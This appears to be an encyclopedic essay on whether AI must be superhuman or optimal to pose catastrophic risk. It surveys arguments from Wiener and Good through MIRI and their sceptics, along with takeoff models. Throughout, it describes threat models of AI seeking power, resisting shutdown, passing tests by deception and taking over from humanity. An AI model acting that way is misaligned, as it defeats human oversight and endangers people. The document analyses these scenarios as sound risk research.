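# Does advanced AI have to be superhuman or optimal to pose serious risk?

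## What the question is and where it came from

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause a worldwide catastrophe. The best-known arguments for that view describe a machine that outthinks all of humanity, pursues one goal without ever choosing badly, and goes from harmless to unstoppable within days. Such a machine would plainly be dangerous if its goal were bad. People disagree about whether an AI that falls short of this description would be dangerous too.

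The disagreement is about whether a superhuman or perfectly rational machine is necessary for serious risk or merely sufficient. A hydrogen bomb is sufficient to destroy a city but not necessary, since fires destroyed cities long before anyone built one. If serious risk requires such a machine, then a good argument that nobody will ever build one is also a good argument against the risk. But if the machine is just one possible cause of disaster among others, the argument rules out only that cause.

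In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) complained that most discussion had settled on a single story in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He thought this could happen, but conceded that critics have a point when they object that every one of the story's many parts has to come true.

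### Four properties of the machine in the story

The machine in the story is highly capable, has a broad range of abilities, judges optimally and arrives suddenly. Each of these can be true without the others.

Level of ability is how well a system does a task, and "superhuman" means better than the best humans. Chess programs show that a system can be superhuman without improving quickly, doing other tasks or being optimal. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rated the chess programs of the day as fair amateurs. The best ones now beat every human player, but they took decades to reach that level, can only play chess, and still lose to newer programs.

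Breadth is how many different tasks a system can do. An ordinary office worker has breadth because she can draft letters, plan journeys, calm down customers and learn new software, though she is not the best in the world at any of them. Human-level AI is similarly broad and can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do at a computer. A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, combines breadth with a higher level of ability. It is much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

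An optimal system always chooses the action that best serves its goal. Economists have an exact version of this. Give every possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility, for how desirable it is, and let P(o | a) be the probability of that outcome if the system takes action a. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes, and an optimal system picks the action with the highest total every time. In tic-tac-toe a small program can manage perfect play, because the game has few moves and a complete theory. Its perfection makes it no better than a careful ten-year-old. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the game as a classic example of a task with no room above human level. Outside such toys, perfection is out of reach. Maximising expected utility is computationally intractable, Grace points out,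 so every real system that pursues goals does so imperfectly, and that includes people.

How quickly powerful AI arrives is more a matter of how events unfold than of what the AI is like. Wiener described checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Their skill came suddenly, but in only one game, and they remained clumsy at finishing off an opponent. Great power might also arrive slowly. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI the "takeoff". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that even a gradual takeoff could leave one side with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination.

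### From Turing to Bostrom

In a 1951 talk titled "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* as a precedent but did not elaborate.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that machines could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. Machines do a limited range of tasks much faster and more precisely than people, so their operators may not understand what a machine has done until it has finished. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall, and a factory owner whose plant maximises the output of bottles goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped. Wiener also expected people to use learning machines to run a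 push-button war. People would have to train these machines on war games, since enough experience of real nuclear war would probably mean that humanity was already gone. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

Wiener's argument did not require an optimal machine either. Perfect play is possible in tic-tac-toe, he wrote, but chess, war and business have no complete theory. His example was Admiral Nelson, who beat the continental navies because he judged their inexperience correctly. If Nelson had assumed that they would make the best possible moves, he would have faced a long and possibly losing fight. Wiener thought that working game-playing machines resembled expert but limited human players, and that the brain would stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. So one of the oldest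 detailed versions of the argument involves a machine that is fallible and, in most respects, less intelligent than its operator. The argument does require that the operator has connected the machine to something important and cannot intervene quickly enough. The size of the harm then depends on what the machine is connected to, and in Wiener's examples it ranges from the ruin of a bottle-maker to the ruin of a country.

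The idea of a vastly superhuman machine comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and some researchers still forecast such an explosion. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

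The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought optimality into the question. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and improve itself unless something explicitly counteracts those tendencies. His example in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot that picks whichever actions best serve its chess. It will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It will also break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, without needing any ill will towards anybody.

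A real robot might be too muddled to follow this reasoning. Omohundro answered this objection with an argument from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards, and anyone who notices the flaw can profit from it. In markets and in nature, agents with such inconsistencies lose out once a competitor exploits them. Omohundro argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code would go further and remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. The limit of that process is a system that maximises expected utility. Much depends on how close real systems would come to that limit, and the talk gives no estimate. Fourteen years later, Grace complained that nobody had measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how much consistency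 it takes to produce a disaster.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Good's machine with Omohundro's and brought the argument to a wide readership. Sotala summarizes the book's central claim as being that an AI could become superintelligent, and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world.

### The standard argument in steps

The full argument needs more than two steps. Grace wrote out a version of it in order to look for holes. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, asked why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic and why anyone would deploy them. Together the two accounts give roughly this:

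1. People will build AI systems more capable than the most capable human. Superhuman ability enters here.
2. These systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they will tend to choose actions because they bring about some outcome. Optimality enters here if "goal-directed" means maximising expected utility. On a looser reading it does not.
3. Many of the systems will be misaligned: they will pursue ends, or behave in ways, that their developers and users did not intend. This requires neither superhuman ability nor optimality.
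4. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the systems will seek power. Optimality enters again, because a system that passes up many useful opportunities may pass up this one.
5. Developers will deploy the systems anyway, because competition rewards haste and a misaligned system may look safe during testing. Optimality plays no part, though passing the tests by deception would take some skill.
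6. The systems will gain power in spite of human resistance. Superhuman ability enters for the second time.
7. Humanity will lose control of its future for good, or die out.

The meaning of "superhuman" can change over the course of this list. Grace uses it for systems *somewhat* more capable than the most capable human, whereas Good's machine far surpasses everyone. It is easier to believe that people will build a system like Grace's, but a machine like Good's would more plausibly win a struggle with humanity. An argument that starts with the weaker sense and later relies on the stronger one is incomplete unless something like Good's intelligence explosion leads from the first kind of system to the second.

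AI could also gain power without superhuman intelligence, and Bales and colleagues mention two ways this might happen. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable but not superhuman AIs might cooperate and prevail by numbers. People might also hand power over, as a military might give an AI control of its drones.

Optimality makes ordinary goals dangerous. Grace observes that someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy in a world of red cubes, but they are rivals if each project might fail for lack of energy. A true maximiser is a rival to everyone else in the same way. But a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace imagines a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.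 She thinks that humans are perhaps not very far from the thermostat end, and that they are alarming enough already.

### How the answer depends on the harm

"Serious risk" covers harms of very different sizes. According to the page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is too small to be a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses is large enough. The page gives no exact threshold between them. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious worldwide harm and sets the threshold at 10 million deaths.

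An existential risk is graver than other serious risks because it threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential (Bostrom, 2013, *Existential Risk*). Permanence is the important part of this definition. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, distinguished terminal disasters from endurable ones, which victims can recover from or cope with.

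An AI would not need superhuman intelligence to cause ten million deaths. Sotala remarks that anyone who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI in that position would not need to be brilliant, or even consistent. The open questions are how an AI would gain such a position, which Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", and whether anyone could stop it in time.

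The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that gaining lasting control over humanity may be far harder than destroying it, since control may require a position secure against any present or future attack. An AI would have to keep winning against people with powerful AI tools of their own. Superhuman ability seems most necessary for this kind of risk, unless people give the AI control.

An AI could cause human extinction without ever having a decisive strategic advantage, for example by killing everyone and perishing in the process. But extinction would take about eight hundred times as many deaths as Sotala's threshold, and the last survivors would presumably be the hardest to reach. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) found it conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence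 or fully general reasoning, though they wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose such a risk.

### Where AI and the debate stand in December 2026

AI is now superhuman in parts of mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Grace pointed out in 2022 that this kind of jump is possible in mathematics. If the best humans can solve problems only up to a certain difficulty, the first AI to solve a slightly harder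 one is only mildly better than the best human, but it also surpasses human society as a whole. But the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described AI performance as "jagged", according to the summary in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, while systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

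Some people argue that the danger comes from vastly superhuman AI, which will probably arrive fast. Sceptics reply that the case for risk assumes abilities and a perfect pursuit of goals that no real system will have. Both sides often assume that only such a system could do the damage, and they disagree about whether anyone will build it. A third position rejects that assumption and holds that imperfect AI is dangerous enough if it has the wrong abilities or is in the wrong place.

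## The view that the danger comes from superhuman AI arriving quickly

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out this view in full. MIRI has worked for about two decades on how to control superintelligent AI. It expects human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like today's understanding and methods, and its research leadership puts the chance above 90% unless governments step in soon. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

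*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, one of the book's online resources, explains that the book's title is meant like a warning to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, though it sounds like a claim of certainty. The resource does hold that extinction is by far the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI.

### Why MIRI expects the machine to win

MIRI first argues that human ability is not the upper limit for AI. Evolution did not design the brain for science, and people are bad at some of the basic operations science requires, such as mental arithmetic. Larger brains were hard to evolve because the birth canal could widen only so far before it interfered with walking, but engineers can sometimes build a larger machine just by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI therefore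 thinks AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, and long projects go wrong in ways that nobody planned for. To finish one, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and keep going. MIRI thinks this persistence is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so a company that trains a system to persist will also train it to pursue goals. If the goal is wrong, a person who tries to correct the system or switch it off becomes another obstacle, as with Omohundro's chess robot.

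On this view, a superintelligence does not need to be optimal to be dangerous either. MIRI's favourite comparison is with Stockfish, a chess program that takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win. A player who is far enough ahead will still win after a mistake, as a grandmaster would after carelessly losing a pawn to a beginner. A superintelligence could also prepare several takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to work. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, which would give them almost two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI compares a war against them to an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one.

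The last part of the argument is that people couldn't fix their mistakes as they went along. Engineers normally learn from failure, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no engineers alive to learn from it. They could practise on weaker systems, but those systems have no real chance of taking over, and MIRI doubts that good behaviour without that chance is much evidence of how a system would behave with it.

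### Whether superhuman ability is necessary or only expected

MIRI's main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. This would make superintelligence sufficient for disaster, but it leaves open whether a weaker system could also cause one.

MIRI does not think AI needs superhuman ability to cause harms short of extinction. It wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI, partly because the switch would help with limited mishaps. Its examples are bots that spread false information during a health emergency and AI systems that slow down the internet by getting stuck in loops with each other.

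It comes close to saying that superhuman ability is necessary for extinction. It describes lower levels of capability as "passively safe", and says an AI that treats people as obstacles may be only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise wrote their chapter on the conflict, "We'd Lose", about a superintelligent opponent, and *Resources for Chapter 6* further discusses how hard it would be to counter or contain one.

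But the imaginary nation of scientists is less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Its citizens are as clever as the best humans, and most of their advantage comes from speed. When Grace set out the argument she went on to criticise, she also allowed that minds only slightly beyond our own could destroy humanity quickly if they could find some highly destructive idea. On the whole, MIRI's argument for extinction requires only that an AI be superhuman in some important respect, though MIRI expects one that is superhuman by an enormous margin at everything.

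MIRI says little about weaker systems because it thinks AI with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly. How much the dangers of human-level AI matter depends on the speed of this takeoff. They would hardly matter if superintelligence followed within a few weeks, but they could be most of what people have to deal with if it took fifteen years.

### How AI could speed up AI research

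The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is a modern version of Good's feedback loop. Researchers use an AI to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and some of what they find goes into the next model. That model does the same work faster, or does parts the old one couldn't, so the model after it arrives sooner. Eventually the researchers may have nothing left to do. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario of this kind from Anthropic, in which only the supply of computing power limits the pace. Anthropic warned that flaws might build up along with abilities, as rare cases of misaligned behaviour became more frequent and harder to understand.

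A loop like this can run without causing an explosion. Suppose that each time the AI's ability doubles, research goes s times faster, but the next doubling takes k times as much work as the last one. If T(n) is the time that doubling number n takes, then

T(n + 1) = (k / s) × T(n).

If k is smaller than s, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months, s is 2 and k is 1.5. The second doubling then takes 9 months and the third about 7. The first ten take just under four years, and all the later ones combined would take less than three months, which is physically absurd, so some other limit would have to cut the process short. Now suppose the AI still improves itself but has to wait for its experiments, so research goes only 1.4 times faster with each doubling. With the other numbers unchanged, the second doubling takes almost 13 months, the third almost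 14, and the first ten nearly 14 years.

This is a toy model, and "ability" has no natural unit in which to measure a doubling. Still, it shows where people disagree. Diminishing returns make k larger, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Chip shortages and slow experiments make s smaller.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where the supply of chips is fixed and only software improves. Forethought concludes that even then, the first AI systems that can do all of AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation might take months to train. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have made experiments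 and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI systems that kept improving algorithms could keep reducing both delays.

A rule from engineering called Amdahl's law gives a reason for doubt. If AI makes a fraction p of the work f times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / f).

If a researcher spends half their time writing code, and AI makes that ten times faster, the research overall goes about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to research that depends on legal agreements between universities, approvals for genomic data, hiring and peer review, each of which can take months. An AI company can skip most of these steps, but it still has to wait for training runs.

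MIRI accepts that there are bottlenecks, noting that a car that is a hundred times faster won't let you buy groceries a hundred times faster. It answers that fast thinkers would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are so expensive. This is a fair answer where good simulations exist. It is less convincing for AI research, because researchers who can't predict the result of a training run have to carry it out. MIRI itself says that AI companies have little ability to predict what their next generation of systems will be able to do.

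### Jumps and fast growth

A sudden arrival may mean a jump, in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it with nothing in between, or fast continuous growth, in which AI passes through every level quickly. The explosive case in the toy model is continuous. With continuous growth, there is always a slightly weaker system that people can study or use to help defend against the newer one.

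MIRI's best examples come from games. According to *The Problem*, Go programs went within a year from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human three days later. It was mediocre for part of that time, but anyone who saw it only on the first and last days would have thought its ability had jumped. An AI that a company trains in private for months and then releases could give the public the same impression.

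Go may be unusual. Critics who share much of MIRI's concern have objected that AI took much longer to get from competent to better than the best humans in chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in photographs. A defender replied that this typically takes less than ten years and often only a few. By then the two sides agreed on most of the history and were arguing about whether a few years is fast. It is fast for a technology that might end in superintelligence, but it also leaves several years in which AI is good at many things and reliably better than people at only some of them.

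Recent measurements seem to show fast growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the length of task AI can reliably complete alone, measured by how long a human would need. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. The length used to double every seven months, or grow about threefold a year. It now doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold a year. At the faster rate, AI would get from four-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks in about 28 months, passing through every length in between.

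Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen even more steeply. Mazeika and colleagues introduced this test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

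That rise could reflect steady progress, because the index gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. A steadily improving agent can score close to zero for a long time and then climb quickly as one type of project after another passes the threshold. Whether the underlying progress was steady or sudden, the scores show that AI became useful for a lot of paid work in about a year, and that the best agent's work still falls short of a professional's on almost six projects in ten.

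### How much AI research AI does now

The toy model requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, and the companies have begun to publish estimates. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion, though the upward trend is easier to believe. Another Anthropic experiment, which The Next Web also describes, compared Claude's ideas for what to do next with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions, to see whose were better. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

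Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers a risk report that Anthropic published in August, the same month as the 26% estimate. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the company's new code. Amdahl's law explains how both can be true. Once code takes little time to write, researchers spend their time on the remaining work, such as deciding what to try and waiting for results.

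Google DeepMind saw even less of an effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

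A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have changed its view, or the two positions may be compatible, since "recursive self-improvement" can mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is a much weaker claim than that AI does the job alone. In the toy model, progress stays exactly steady when k equals s, so AI help might be a major factor in Google's progress and still only offset the growing difficulty of the work.

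Outside the AI companies, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared recent discoveries with the historical record. METR found an apparently clear acceleration in solved mathematics problems, though it had trouble constructing a reliable baseline. It also collected records of algorithmic efficiency for seven problems, including how fast people can train a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10). AI had contributed to the records for both of these, but none of the seven showed a clear acceleration. This result matters more for takeoff than the mathematics result because the feedback loop depends on better training algorithms. It isn't decisive, since the leading companies don't publish everything they find and the data stop in August 2026.

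AI already helps to build AI, though people are still part of the process. The best evidence that this loop is speeding up is METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which now doubles every four months instead of every seven. But companies were also buying more chips and spending more on training, and either could account for some of the change. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were already divided over how to interpret such evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers saw the use of AI in research as a sign of fully automated research and rapid acceleration to come, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Figures published since then make "mundane" hard to defend as a description of how much work AI does. Its effect on the pace of research could still be mundane according to Google's report, but Anthropic's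 report fits that view poorly.

### Forecasts

How soon powerful AI arrives and how suddenly it arrives are separate questions, since it might come late and all at once, or soon and in small steps. According to The Next Web, executives imply that fully autonomous self-improvement will arrive in roughly 2027 to 2028. The publication calls this a large leap from today's narrow version of self-improvement.

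Professional forecasters give much later dates for a different milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 2047. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The panel's median dates are later than that, even though its milestone seems easier to reach.

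Part of the difference comes from the word "every" in the panel's milestone. An AI could be superhuman at AI research but still worse than a good family lawyer, and the milestone would not be met. If MIRI is right about the feedback loop, AI research is the occupation that matters, and AI would surpass people in the others soon afterwards. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before that year's most striking results in mathematics.

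Some forecasters try to model takeoff itself. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, one company's large training runs do little to limit how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Forethought's fast scenario relies on a similar assumption, but an estimate about a single company can't show that the whole field would keep advancing without such runs.

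Superintelligence might also arrive without self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper of June 2026 on what could come after human-level AI, treats recursive self-improvement as one of four routes. The others are larger models, a new kind of algorithm, and many human-level systems working together. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, the paper's central conclusion is that growing computing power would produce a superintelligence even if individual models never got past human level. AI as a whole would then become vastly superhuman without a sudden improvement in any single model.

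### If takeoff is slow

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The third question matters much more if takeoff is slow. If human-level systems are around for several years first, people will build superhuman AI in a world that already has millions of capable but flawed AI workers. Some of these could help with safety research or guard against the newer systems. One of MIRI's critics thought that three years with human-level systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

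MIRI's defenders think that extra time helps less than it seems to. One of them compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but one day it will be able to burn the city down, and then everything they have learned has to work the first time. It makes little difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. If two dozen things change as it grows, keepers who notice twelve of them early and foresee another six will have done very well, but six will still surprise them.

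The critics replied that a test always differs from real use in some way, and that the difference is often harmless. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who claims that lessons from weak AI will fail for strong AI has to say which difference would make them fail. The most worrying candidate is that an AI might behave well only while it has no opportunity to take over. That is a serious reason for concern about powerful systems at any speed of takeoff. But a slow takeoff would still let people learn a lot, including how often AI systems misbehave when they aren't trying to hide it.

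A slow takeoff also gives flawed systems more time to do damage. Grace distinguishes a superhuman AI that rapidly destroys humanity from AI systems that gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, and the second process doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo similarly argues that a gradual takeoff could still leave one side dominant. MIRI expects AI to become more entangled with the world economy over time, so each year of useful but imperfect AI would make the most advanced systems more expensive to shut down.

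## The sceptical view that the case for risk assumes unrealistic abilities

Most sceptics of the standard argument agree that AI will be powerful. They doubt that anyone will build the machine MIRI describes, or that it could do what MIRI expects. Their objections are that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that self-improvement won't keep accelerating, that intelligence gives only limited power, and that real systems don't pursue goals hard enough. These objections are independent, and each would rule out something different if true.

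### Intelligence as many abilities

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to the word "superhuman" itself. In his 2017 essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he criticised the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI about to climb past. If intelligence were a ladder, we should be able to rank parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas on it, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

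He expected AI to resemble the machines of the industrial revolution, which together can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. He also thought that minds face an engineering trade-off, so that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. A more recent academic version of this view, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to one number is arbitrary. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

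But comparing minds doesn't always require a single number. An AI that scores higher than the best human on every task is superhuman however the tasks are weighted. Kelly has a point when the AI scores higher on some tasks and lower on others, because the answer then depends on the weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already takes this task-by-task approach by referring to "practically every field". Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, also found his arguments unconvincing.

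At most, the trade-off behind this objection makes a superintelligence harder to build. A single ability could still arrive suddenly, and an AI with a few superhuman abilities might take over despite obvious weaknesses. The objection also doesn't rule out smaller catastrophes. A squirrel's skill with acorns is harmless, but a system with an equally narrow talent for breaking into computers could do a great deal of damage.

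Some of what Kelly wrote is now out of date. He asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, and it is now clear that in parts of mathematics they weren't. The trade-off also looks weaker than he thought, because Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams reported, and also writes most of Anthropic's new code. His picture of uneven abilities has held up much better, since the best AI agent still falls short of a professional on most freelance projects. Kelly himself called superhuman AI a remote but possible existential threat. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern how people plan cities.

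### Self-improvement that slows down

In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, the AI researcher François Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves but thought that this typically doesn't lead to an explosion. No system exists in isolation, he said, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. People who study intelligence explosions allow for this. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

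The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion. He granted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputed the claim that it would then quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model in Bostrom's book, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

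Bostrom's model starts from a simple equation. If I is the AI's intelligence, D the effort that goes into improving it and R the difficulty of the next improvement, then

dI/dt = D / R.

Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so that D = cI for some constant c. Everything then depends on how the difficulty changes:

- If R stays constant, dI/dt = cI. Growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last.
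- If R falls as 1/I, dI/dt = cI². Starting from I₀, intelligence follows I(t) = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(cI₀).
- If R rises in proportion to I, dI/dt = c. Intelligence grows by the same amount every year, with no explosion at all.

Bostrom derived an intelligence explosion from the second case. He supported it by supposing that AI had been doubling in ability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. Thorstad replied that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research. Drug research has also become less productive. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars bought more than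 forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AI systems might be better researchers than people, but they would still face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

Thorstad also denies that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

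This last argument depends heavily on the choice of units. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete is now a good candidate, since it doubles roughly every four months. That growth doesn't rebut his point about research productivity, because spending on chips and training has also grown very fast.

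Rising difficulty doesn't by itself rule out an explosion either. If better algorithms also let more copies of the AI run on the same chips, the design effort D might grow as I² instead of I. The difficulty could then rise with the square root of I and there would still be an explosion. Nobody has measured these exponents for an AI that does all of its own research. Thorstad answers that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so the burden of proof is on those who predict sustained explosive growth. Fast trends have indeed often petered out. For example, a famous 1960 model of population growth predicted that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026.

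If Thorstad is right, AI won't suddenly become vastly superhuman. It could still get there slowly, or improve quickly for a while and stop somewhat above the best humans. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

Thorstad thinks that existential risk is harder to argue for without an intelligence explosion. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system would come to dominate the world. It is also harder to see how less powerful systems could destroy humanity. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. But the death toll would be many times Sotala's threshold of ten million. Thorstad's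 standard is reasonable for claims about extinction, but an AI could fail to meet it and still cause the worst disaster in history.

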